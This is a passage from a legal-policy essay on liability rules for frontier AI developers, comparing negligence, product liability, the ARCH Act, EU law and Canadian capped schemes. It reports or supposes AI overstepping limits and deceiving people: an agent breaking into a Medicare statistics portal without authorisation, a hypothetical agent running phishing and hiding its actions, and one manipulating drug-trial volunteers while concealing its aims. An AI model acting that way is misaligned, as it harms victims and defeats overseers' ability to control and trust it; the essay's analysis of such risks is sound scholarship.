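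Most advocates of strict liability would confine it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, so it would not apply to the programming lesson. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw that line without weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers break in and defenders repair the flaws, and once many such models exist, releasing another may help the defenders more. This reasoning works well for software but less well for biology. Ramakrishnan himself treats the ability to design new pathogens as plausibly abnormally dangerous, and it is hard to see what the public would lose if a developer kept that ability from ordinary users. His argument is therefore stronger for everyday uses than for the capabilities that most worry his opponents.

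Weil raises a different difficulty, which is that a claimant in negligence must normally identify a precaution the defendant should have taken, and there may be none for behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all can be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can extend this far, but the test in the drug case would be hard to meet, because a developer could point to millions of people who used its model safely and profitably.

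### When the model's behaviour is evidence enough

Ramakrishnan wants to reform negligence law. It rarely compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent might have no claim against anyone. A human agent would be liable for fraud, but a model is not a legal person. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

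He also thinks some claimants should be able to reach a jury without investigating the developer's testing. His proposed "malfunction" doctrine would apply when a model did something closely comparable to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. The claimant would prove what the model did and that it caused the injury. The judge would then have to send the case to the jury, which could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone but would not have to. The developer could offer evidence of its care.

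The lawsuit over Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, shows what the proposed doctrine would change. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model passed. Under the doctrine, a jury that believed the chatbot had encouraged the suicide could find OpenAI careless even if the family had no evidence about the testing schedule. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot's conduct caused the death.

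In ordinary negligence law, a claimant must also show that the carelessness itself caused the harm. If a badly tested model gave dangerous advice, for example, the claimant must show that better testing would probably have prevented it. Weil argues that this is very hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan responds that courts often relax the requirement when carelessness is clear. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a drug overdose case, which held that a jury may find that a careless act caused an accident if the act was careless because it made that kind of accident more likely. This leniency would help many claimants, but it depends on the judge.

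Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove it had been careful once a malfunction was proved. This would apply Canada's strict liability rule to compensation instead of punishment. The milder version leaves the final burden of proof on the claimant.

Canadian courts could adopt the milder version with little change, though reversing the burden of proof would be a larger step. In *Fontaine v. British Columbia* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to weigh circumstantial evidence of negligence alongside the other evidence, without a special doctrine. A judge could already treat a chatbot's encouragement of suicide as evidence of poor design or testing.

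Either version fits misbehaviour better than misuse. If a model helps a terrorist who has spent weeks getting round its safeguards, it has done what its user wanted. The parties would then argue over whether people can legitimately expect a model to resist such a determined attack, which is close to asking how much care the developer should have taken.

### Product liability: proving a defect

Product liability lies between negligence and liability without fault. The injured person need not prove the manufacturer was careless, but must prove the product was defective. In American law, a product that departs from its own design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck, is defective however careful the factory was. When the design itself is dangerous, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A missing or inadequate warning can also be a defect.

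The cracked-bottle rule is the strictest of these, but it would seldom apply to AI, because a flaw in a model usually appears in every copy. Claimants would mostly have to challenge the design, arguing, for example, that the developer should have used a better filter or more safety training. The court would weigh the extra safety against the cost and any loss of usefulness, much as a negligence court would. Some American courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. Ramakrishnan considers this arguably the only truly strict test of design, though he notes that claimants who win under it could often have won a negligence claim by inference.

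American courts have not decided whether an AI model is a product. A federal court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as one in 2025, but the parties settled the case in January 2026. Product liability also normally requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. Negligence does not, so it covers two cases that product liability would miss: a model that thieves steal from a poorly secured server, and one that does damage while the developer is using it internally.

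The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states, would declare frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers. A developer could avoid that status only by proving that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration. The developer also could not argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously.

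The bill's test for a defect relies heavily on care. A court would consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop the model, whether the developer maintained "reasonable safety and security protocols", and whether its testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Following the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer whose model fell short of those practices. The developer would have to keep its safety records for at least six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted against it. Ramakrishnan worries that product liability pays too little attention to a company's procedures. This bill brings the procedures back in, and in doing so turns much of the question of defect into one of negligence. (The institute's ARCH Act is much stricter.)

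In most of Canada, product liability already depends largely on negligence. A buyer may have a contract claim against the seller without proving fault, but a bystander who sues the manufacturer normally has to prove carelessness in design, manufacture or warnings. Quebec is the main exception. Its Civil Code makes manufacturers liable for safety defects without proof of fault, unless they prove both that nobody could have known of the defect given the state of knowledge at the time and that they warned people once they learned of it.

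The European Union has chosen a similar compromise. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If they show that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. This resembles Ramakrishnan's stronger proposal, except that the manufacturer has to disprove the defect and cannot avoid liability just by proving that it was careful.

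The directive's state-of-the-art defence is also narrower than due diligence. The manufacturer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that tested conscientiously but missed a discoverable flaw could not use the defence. A developer that knew of a weakness it could not repair probably couldn't either, because the defence covers only defects that were undiscoverable. For example, developers have known for years that users can get around a model's safeguards through prompting, and nobody has found a complete fix. The relevant period lasts as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that hosts its own model would have to keep up with new research after release. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product on certain conditions.

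### Who decides what was reasonable?

The weakest point of all these rules, except the strictest parts of product liability, is that someone must decide what a careful developer would have done. Courts normally look first at what others in the trade do, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their safety practices can change within months. A judge trying a case three years after a release would have to reconstruct what was reasonable in a single quarter.

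Industry practice may also be too lax, and American courts have long been willing to say so. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have warned them of a storm, although hardly any of their competitors carried them. Canadian courts defer more to standard practice on technical matters. In *ter Neuzen v. Korn* (1995), a medical case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges and juries generally cannot find a standard practice negligent on complex scientific questions unless it is full of obvious risks. If courts extended that rule to AI, the leading developers would largely set their own standard of care.

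Ramakrishnan thinks critics exaggerate how much courts would need to understand. In a case about a dangerous car, nobody has to explain every engineering choice; the court can look at the company's policies, its decision to sell and the accident record. A court could likewise ask what an AI developer tested, what it found, who objected and why it released the model anyway. These questions would expose a developer that ignored its own warnings, but they would help less when the developer ran every test then in use and the dispute is whether it should have invented another.

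Shifting the burden of proof to the developer solves part of the problem by sparing the claimant an expensive search for evidence that the developer already holds. It also means that the developer loses when nobody can tell what reasonable care required. The rule could therefore work almost like absolute liability while standards remain unsettled, and it would become more lenient as good practice became easier to identify. This is attractive for a technology whose dangers are poorly understood.

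But even when the developer bears the burden of proof, the judge needs a standard for assessing its evidence. If the developer proves that it spent six weeks testing whether its model would help with biological weapons and hired two outside teams, the judge must still decide whether that was enough. The developer will also have most of the expert witnesses and a file prepared with such a trial in mind. The refinery and pipeline cases in British Columbia show how differently judges can treat unfamiliar hazards even when the accused always bears the burden. Errors in judging reasonable care also affect how much developers spend on safety, and the effect depends on which side the courts tend to favour.

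A regulator could set the standard in advance, and Bill C-34 relies on a regulator to do so. The bill lists factors for judging a social media company's measures, including their effectiveness and the company's technical and financial capacity, but has no such list for chatbots. Much would depend on regulations that do not exist yet. The law firm Torys, in *Bill C-34* (2026), counts more than 30 powers for the Commission to make them, and each proposed regulation must go out for public comment. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition MP citing the government's estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance. Developers may release several generations of models in that time. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary has asked the committee to name in the bill some of the subjects that safety plans must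 address, including addictive design, so that companies know from the first day what the Commission will look for.

Written rules cannot settle every case either. In *Ryan v. Victoria (City)* (1999), a motorcyclist fell after his wheel caught in a gap beside a railway track. The railways had complied with the federal safety rules, but the Supreme Court of Canada still found them negligent. An AI developer that had met every published requirement could also be found negligent if it ignored a danger the rules did not yet cover.

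Ramakrishnan calls for regulation that would let government bodies or neutral experts check developers' work before anyone is hurt, rather than leaving the standard to courts. This is partly because he fears that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for dangers. Proof of care would then rest on more than the developer's own records. But the checks would not help someone injured by a danger that neither the developer nor the inspectors could have found. A Canadian court would acquit the developer, as one acquitted MacMillan Bloedel, and the injured person would get nothing in a negligence claim.

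## The case for liability regardless of care

Gabriel Weil thinks reasonable care is the wrong test for the most capable models, because a developer can follow the best practice of the time and still leave a serious danger. He would hold the developer liable anyway, as American law already does with people who blast rock or keep tigers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill that would apply this rule to catastrophes.

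### Weil's argument

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in Noema, focuses largely on the questions that courts leave out of negligence cases. When the driver of an SUV runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI cases the same way, checking that the developer had done the usual safety training and testing, but not whether it should have built a model that nobody fully understood. If a user got round the safeguards and ran an enormous internet scam, the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

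Weil probably underrates negligence on that last point. If a company releases a model after an engineer warns that a safeguard will fail, the warning is strong evidence of carelessness, and Ramakrishnan argues that a release can be careless in itself. Weil's case is better where the developer had no stronger safeguard to use. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, an AI safety bill, Anthropic said that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and the shortfall contributed to the harm. Anthropic conceded in the same letter that best practices in AI safety are still a subject of original research. Weil replies that a developer could follow all of them and its model could still help someone shut down a city's power grid. The responsible choice might be to hold the model back until safety research catches up, but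 a developer has little financial reason to wait if following best practice protects it from lawsuits.

The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), also argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden for victims, because the choices that matter are hidden inside a few laboratories. This argument supports making developers prove they took care more than it supports ignoring care.

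Someone also has to bear the losses that nobody could have prevented. The developer chose to run the risk and hoped to profit from it, while a bystander did neither. Weil doubts that making the developer pay would slow useful AI much. If a product's benefits clearly exceed its risks, the developer can charge customers more to cover the expected damages, so only products whose expected harm comes close to their benefits will become unprofitable. This works less well when most of the benefits go to people who pay nothing, as in Ramakrishnan's dosage example.

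### When an activity is abnormally dangerous

In theory, Weil's rule needs no new statute, because American courts already impose liability without fault for "abnormally dangerous" activities. The Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, lists six factors for judges to weigh: how likely the activity is to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its danger. The Third Restatement reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

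Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify as an activity that carries liability regardless of care, since few firms do it and it may come to pose unusually large risks. They add that courts are generally reluctant to extend the list of such activities.

Whether reasonable care could have prevented the harm can decide a case. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper liable without fault, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and so negligence law was adequate. This reasoning would be awkward for both sides in an AI case. The developer would have to argue that reasonable care makes its models safe, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic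 and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The claimant would have to argue that care could not have removed the danger, which is hard to reconcile with an alternative claim that the developer was careless.

Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on whether one counts developers or users. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use them. The Third Restatement treats the supply of electricity and gas as common usage, even where a single company provides it, because it reaches most buildings in the community. A developer could make the same argument about its chatbot. It could also point to the social value of its models, but blasting had social value too, and courts still held blasters liable regardless of care.

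A developer can make training much safer by sealing off the model from outside systems, so a judge who followed *Indiana Harbor* might see no need for a rule stricter than negligence. Release looks more like an activity that care cannot make safe, because users keep finding ways round safeguards. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to impose liability regardless of care on manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. For example, a blaster is liable for the harm an explosion causes, but the company that sold the dynamite usually is not. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work, which anyone can then copy and run) resembles the dynamite seller. One that runs the model only on its own servers is closer to the owner of a tiger, because it keeps control of the model.

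A court that applied the ordinary test would therefore probably refuse to treat frontier AI as a whole as abnormally dangerous, though it might make an exception for a hosted model with a known and grave capability. Claimants in Canada would face even more difficulty. In *Smith v. Inco* (2011), a case about nickel from a refinery, Ontario's Court of Appeal declined to adopt a general rule of liability without fault for unusually hazardous activities, preferring to leave that to legislatures.

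### What the ARCH Act would do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness or intent. Alex Tsalidis wrote it for any US state to adopt, and it was published on 24 July 2026. Section 5 declares the development, training and release of a frontier model by a frontier developer to be abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to weigh the factors used to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The developer could not argue that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

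Harm is catastrophic under the bill if it reaches any of four thresholds:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

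Deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over any twelve months can be added together to meet the threshold, so a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year might meet it without any disaster that made the news. Each family's claim would then depend on the other 99 deaths.

The thresholds fit the bill's reasoning poorly. Someone who blasts rock pays for even a single broken window, because liability depends on the danger of the activity, not the size of the accident. Under the ARCH Act, the families of 99 victims would still have to prove carelessness or a defect, while the families of 100 would not. (SB 3444 in Illinois would do the reverse, removing negligence claims at the same number.) The institute's summary calls frontier development ultra-hazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm, but whether an activity is dangerous does not depend on whether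 harm later occurs. The thresholds are easier to justify on practical grounds, because they mostly exclude the everyday uses where Ramakrishnan's worry about lost benefits is strongest.

All the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable. Victims could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that company could then recover shares from the others according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The chain includes the base model's developer, any frontier developer that materially changed the model, and any that released its weights. It excludes contributions too remote for a reasonable judge or jury to treat as a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to justify liability.

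This arrangement could be hard on the original developer. Suppose a start-up takes a frontier model with published weights, strips out the safeguards and sells the result to anyone who asks. If the start-up has never trained a frontier model itself, the bill does not make it liable. The original developer would owe the victims all the damages due under the bill, which gives it a right to contribution only from other frontier developers. The chain also covers distillation, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs. The bill makes no exception for a rival that does this without permission, so a developer might have to pay for a disaster that an unauthorised imitation caused.

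Developers that publish weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, for five years after release. Liability for models that stay on the developer's servers has no such time limit, and the general rule does not mention foreseeability. The bill is somewhat more lenient towards developers that give up control, perhaps because they can no longer repair or withdraw what they released, but that reason does little for people harmed after the five years end.

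Everyone else is exempt from liability under the Act unless they share management control with a developer in the chain. The exemptions cover cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, universities, ordinary users, and businesses that deploy a model, resell it or build it into a product. They remain liable under existing law, as does a terrorist who misuses the model.

The bill also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability under the Act. The institute wants to stop developers from passing their risk to smaller customers by contract. Read literally, though, the clause would also void a developer's liability insurance, since an insurance policy is a contract that requires an outsider to cover that liability. A court would probably avoid that result, but the drafters should have excluded insurance expressly. Developers could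 not use their terms of service to limit liability or force victims into arbitration, and victims would have six years to sue from the time they discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

Besides compensation, the bill would let the state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit where a model disrupts critical infrastructure. These penalties are the part of the bill closest to absolute liability in the Canadian sense. The argument that a bystander should not bear the loss supports compensation, but it does not justify the penalties. It is also unclear what would count as a "violation", since section 5 makes developers pay for harm but does not forbid them to do anything. A catastrophe with 300 deaths might be one violation or 300.

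The bill sets no cap on damages and does not require developers to carry insurance or hold any minimum assets.

Legislators in Rhode Island have considered a narrower rule, Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design. It was still a proposal when he defended it in June 2025. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and hides what it has done. To hold the developer liable under SB 358, a victim would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so the bill would let a court presume that the model had the same state of mind the court would infer in a person who behaved that way. The developer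 could rebut this presumption.

SB 358 has no minimum number of victims, so one person whose bank account was emptied could sue. But it would not make the developer liable for deliberate misuse, the first example of catastrophe in the institute's summary of the ARCH Act.

### What a claimant would still have to prove

Removing the defence of care would shorten a trial, but a claimant under the ARCH Act would still have to prove that a catastrophic harm happened, that a frontier model caused it, and that the defendant was a frontier developer in that model's chain. The case would also need a connection with the state, such as a resident among the victims or a model available there.

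Causation would usually be the hardest of these. If a terrorist consulted a model while making a pathogen, the victims' families would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which is a real advantage over negligence. But they would normally still have to show that the attack would have failed, or killed fewer people, without the model's help. That would be difficult if the terrorist also had a biology degree, textbooks and access to a rival company's model. Records of the conversations might settle the question, but the developer holds them, and there may be none if the terrorist ran published weights on a private computer. The institute's complaint that victims cannot prove what they cannot see also applies here, and the bill does not shift the burden of proof on causation.

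Victims of smaller harms that add up may not know they have a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to help steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system.

A developer might also escape liability when someone deliberately misuses its model. Courts now tend to hold that another person's crime breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and AI companies have warned about misuse so often that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. The ARCH Act covers misuse of published weights, because it applies to harm from "any deployment" of them. For other models, it rules out the defence that the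 model behaved unexpectedly but doesn't address crimes by users. A developer could therefore argue that a terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths. The institute plainly wants that argument to fail, and adding a sentence about users' crimes to the bill would ensure that it does.

Weil accepts that some contributions to danger are too indirect for any lawsuit. When Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, it may have helped other companies catch up with the leading laboratories. If the leaders then rushed out products carelessly and one of them hurt someone, nobody could plausibly sue Meta. A voter couldn't plausibly sue over AI-generated misinformation in an election either.

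### Which developers the bill covers

The bill's text and the institute's summary differ on who is covered. Under the text, a frontier developer is a company that has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The text defines a frontier model by its general abilities and its capacity to cause harm on the bill's catastrophic scale, with no reference to computing. The summary instead applies the 10^26 figure to the models.

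The difference became important in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 operations. The summary's version of the rule would exempt those models however much harm they did, while the bill's text would cover them if Anthropic had exceeded that figure in at least one training run. Anthropic seems to have done so, since the report said that most of its 2026 models, not all, were below the figure. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the company's largest models probably exceeded it.

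The text is the better version, because a developer could not escape liability by making its next model more efficient. But a company that had never needed a run of that size could release an equally dangerous model and face no liability under the Act, and this gap will widen as training methods improve. The bill also does not define what counts as a single run. Developers train a model on text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks for rewards, and they sometimes train an old model further. A developer near the threshold would have good reason to count these stages separately.

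Outsiders may find it hard to check the count. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about three times the threshold, then revised his estimate after Kaplan's disclosure. A claimant could demand the records in a lawsuit, but would have to decide whether to sue before seeing them.

The institute put the figure in square brackets, which lets each legislature choose its own. A lower figure would cover more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed federal safety cutoff of 10^25 because it could burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection is weaker against a liability rule than against a safety statute, because a small developer would file no forms and owe nothing unless its model caused a catastrophe,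 though it might still find it harder to attract investors.

A legislature could also replace the computing test with one based on the model's capabilities, but that would exclude hardly anyone with a general-purpose model, because any model that has caused a catastrophe was capable of causing one. The number in brackets largely determines who pays.

### Harms too large to compensate

Once the likely damages from a disaster exceed everything a company and its insurers could pay, the prospect of damages gives the company no further financial reason to avoid a worse one. Liability also could not be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

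Weil proposes charging developers for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in cases that came close to being much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, unable to find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the danger the case revealed, since a system willing to deceive people in a drug trial might have done something far worse if it had waited for a better opportunity.

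Invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people, a loss that a court would value at $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but no developer could pay $10 trillion, so it would bear almost none of that cost. Suppose also that near misses are 1,000 times as common as the catastrophe, so the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100 each year. If courts added $10 billion to the damages for each near miss, the developer would face the full expected cost of $100 million a year. If near misses were only ten times as common, courts would have to add $1 trillion each time, which the developer could not pay either.

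Weil uses the same ratios, and says his proposal would work at 1,000 and fail at 10. If warnings are rare, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do. His own example suggests that warnings may be rarest for the worst systems, because a model capable enough to hide its aims would not reveal them for the sake of a drug trial. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen. They would then have to award punitive damages for creating a risk, although American courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

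The ARCH Act has no provision of this kind. It applies only after a catastrophe, which is one of the faults Weil found in Anthropic's 2024 proposal.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in June 2026 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government health body, it found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public files.

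In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and confirmed that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. He also said that the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that the agent had read internal program files and created a test file on the server.

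If the portal had been Canadian, an offence requiring mens rea would probably not reach OpenAI. Canada's crime of unauthorised computer use requires the accused to have acted fraudulently, and nothing in the published record suggests that anyone at the company wanted the agent to break in or knew that it would. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) discusses a similar gap, in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. Krook is writing about punishment, unlike Weil and the institute, and one of his remedies is to create strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm.

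Suppose instead that a Canadian statute prohibited developers from causing or permitting an AI system to enter a computer without authorisation. Courts would presume this to be a strict liability offence in the Canadian sense. The prosecution could prove the act from OpenAI's own apology. The question of control, which the Supreme Court found difficult in *Sault Ste. Marie*, would be easy because the company was running its own agent for its own purposes. OpenAI would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable care. It might say that developers need to test models without safeguards to learn what they can do, and that nobody can watch billions of runs as they happen. The judge would want to know why an agent without safeguards could reach live government websites, and why the run continued after its attempt on the first one failed. The defence would probably fail unless OpenAI has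 good answers that it has not published. The later review, the email and the apology would not help, just as the crab fisher's prompt report did not help him.

If the legislature had clearly made the offence one of absolute liability, the court would convict OpenAI whatever its precautions. On the facts now public, the court would probably also convict if reasonable care were a defence. The verdicts would differ if OpenAI had sealed off the agent properly and the agent had escaped through a flaw that nobody could have found.

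The ARCH Act would not apply, although the institute's summary names OpenAI as a covered developer and the agent's autonomy would be no defence. Nobody died or was physically injured, and no property damage approached $1 billion. The threshold for critical infrastructure requires significant disruption, and copying statistics from a portal disrupted very little. The federal definition that the bill borrows also covers only systems vital to the United States.

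Rhode Island's approach would come closer if the breach had happened there. A person who broke into a server in this way might well have committed a tort, and OpenAI was both the user and the developer, so it could not have blamed anyone else. The agency would still have needed a loss to sue over, such as the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. Weil would then ask the court to treat the breach as a near miss and add punitive damages for whatever larger disaster the agent's behaviour made more likely. He acknowledges that researchers have yet to develop reliable methods for estimating such a risk.

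## The case for liability regardless of care up to a fixed limit

The ARCH Act would not cap a developer's liability or require it to be able to pay. Canada does both in three hazardous industries. Nuclear operators, offshore oil companies and the operators of major oil pipelines must pay for damage without proof of fault, but only up to 1 billion Canadian dollars, and they must show beforehand that they can pay it. Cristian Trout, a researcher at an AI insurance company, has proposed a similar arrangement for frontier developers.

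### Nuclear operators

Section 10 of the *Nuclear Liability and Compensation Act* (2015) makes an operator's liability for a nuclear incident "absolute", so Canadian law sometimes uses the term for compensation as well as punishment. A neighbour who falls ill after a leak must prove that radiation from the plant caused the illness, but need not prove that anyone ran it badly.

Only the operator is liable, which lawyers call channelling. If a valve fails because its manufacturer was careless, the victims cannot sue the manufacturer, and the operator cannot recover what it pays them from the manufacturer. The operator can recover only from an individual who caused the incident on purpose. The UK government's *Nuclear third party liability for advanced nuclear technologies* defends a similar system on the grounds that it helps victims, keeps operators insurable and protects their suppliers from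 claims.

The Canadian Act excludes damage from war but not from terrorism, so an operator would have to pay if terrorists attacked its reactor. The ARCH Act leaves the equivalent question open for models that stay on a developer's servers.

In return, the operator's liability stops at a fixed sum, even if the operator was grossly negligent. The limit is $1 billion for a power reactor and much less for smaller installations, such as $180 million for the Chalk River laboratories and $1.3 million for McMaster University's research reactor, according to Natural Resources Canada. Operators must buy insurance for the full amount from approved insurers, although the minister may let them cover up to half of it in another way, such as a provincial guarantee. Victims have thirty years to claim for injuries, but insurers refuse to cover injury claims made more than ten years after an incident, so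 the federal government covers those later claims.

In May 2026 the Canadian government proposed raising the limit for power reactors to $1.2 billion on 1 January 2027, in the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Nuclear Liability and Compensation Act* (2026). The increase would only offset inflation since 2020. Natural Resources Canada's *Five-Year Reviews and Regulatory Amendments* gave fall 2026 as the date for the final regulations, so the limit remains $1 billion until at least January 2027.

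The government based the original figure on what a controlled release of radiation at a Canadian plant might cost, what insurers could offer at a reasonable price, and what other countries required. It was not an estimate of the worst possible accident, and operators could apparently afford much more. Insurers told the government they could supply the extra cover, and the higher limits would add only about $3 million a year to premiums across the industry, or less than 50 cents a year for an Ontario household.

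The government rejects unlimited liability as "incompatible with international frameworks and insurance market realities". The claim about international frameworks is hard to accept. Japan belongs to the same compensation treaty as Canada, and an opposition MP listed Japan among seven countries with unlimited nuclear liability in a 2014 debate, published in openparliament.ca's *Energy Safety and Security Act*. The claim about insurance is true in the sense that no insurer will sell a policy without a limit.

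The proposal also covers small modular reactors, a new type that Ontario plans to start running around 2030. Their limit would be $60 million plus $600,000 for each megawatt of thermal power, or $600 million for a 900-megawatt reactor. The government would pay for damage between each reactor's limit and $1.2 billion, so victims would have the same total available whichever reactor failed. A legislature could lower the limit for small AI developers and cover the difference in the same way, but it would need a measure of danger as good as thermal power. Training compute is a poor measure, since Anthropic has set records with models trained below the ARCH Act's threshold.

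### Offshore oil and pipelines

The 2014 bill that created the nuclear regime also raised the limit on offshore oil companies' liability without fault to $1 billion, from $30 million in the Atlantic and $40 million in the Arctic. An applicant for permission to drill must show that it has the money.

The Canada Energy Regulator's *Financial Requirements* sets out a similar rule for pipelines. The limit is $1 billion for companies whose pipelines can carry at least 250,000 barrels of oil a day. Limits for smaller oil pipelines are $200 million or $300 million, and those for gas pipelines range from $10 million to $200 million. Each company must hold financial resources at least equal to its limit and keep part of them readily accessible.

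Under both oil regimes, unlike the nuclear one, the limit no longer applies if the company was at fault. Suppose a major pipeline ruptures and causes $3 billion of damage. If nobody can prove fault, the company pays $1 billion and the victims and governments bear the rest. If a claimant proves negligence, the company pays all $3 billion. A nuclear operator would pay $1 billion in either case.

| Scheme | Most that a company pays without proof of fault | If the company was at fault | Proof that it can pay |
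|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power reactors | $1 billion | Same limit | Insurance, or other approved security for up to half |
| Offshore oil | $1 billion | No limit | Financial resources |
| Major oil pipelines | $1 billion | No limit | Financial resources, partly accessible at once |
| Federal environmental penalties | $25,000 per violation | Same limit, unless officials prosecute instead | None |

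The oil rule would suit AI better than the nuclear rule. Canada can reasonably protect even a grossly negligent nuclear operator because the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission licenses every plant and can shut one down. No comparable regulator licenses frontier models in Canada or the United States, so a fixed limit for careless developers would remove one of the few pressures on them. Under the oil rule, victims would collect the first part of their losses without a trial about safety practices, and a developer would still have a financial reason to be careful about larger disasters. The disadvantage is that courts would still have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care in the cases with the most money at stake.

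### Penalties of up to $25,000

The *Environmental Violations Administrative Monetary Penalties Act* (2009) rules out a defence of care (section 11) and limits the penalty for each violation to $5,000 for an individual and $25,000 for a company (section 5). The minister has to prove the violation only on the balance of probabilities, and an employee's act is enough to make the employer liable.

Every violation under this Act is also an offence under another environmental statute. Officials can impose a penalty or prosecute, but not both. They can therefore use the quick penalty procedure for minor cases and save prosecution, where the company can plead due diligence, for serious ones.

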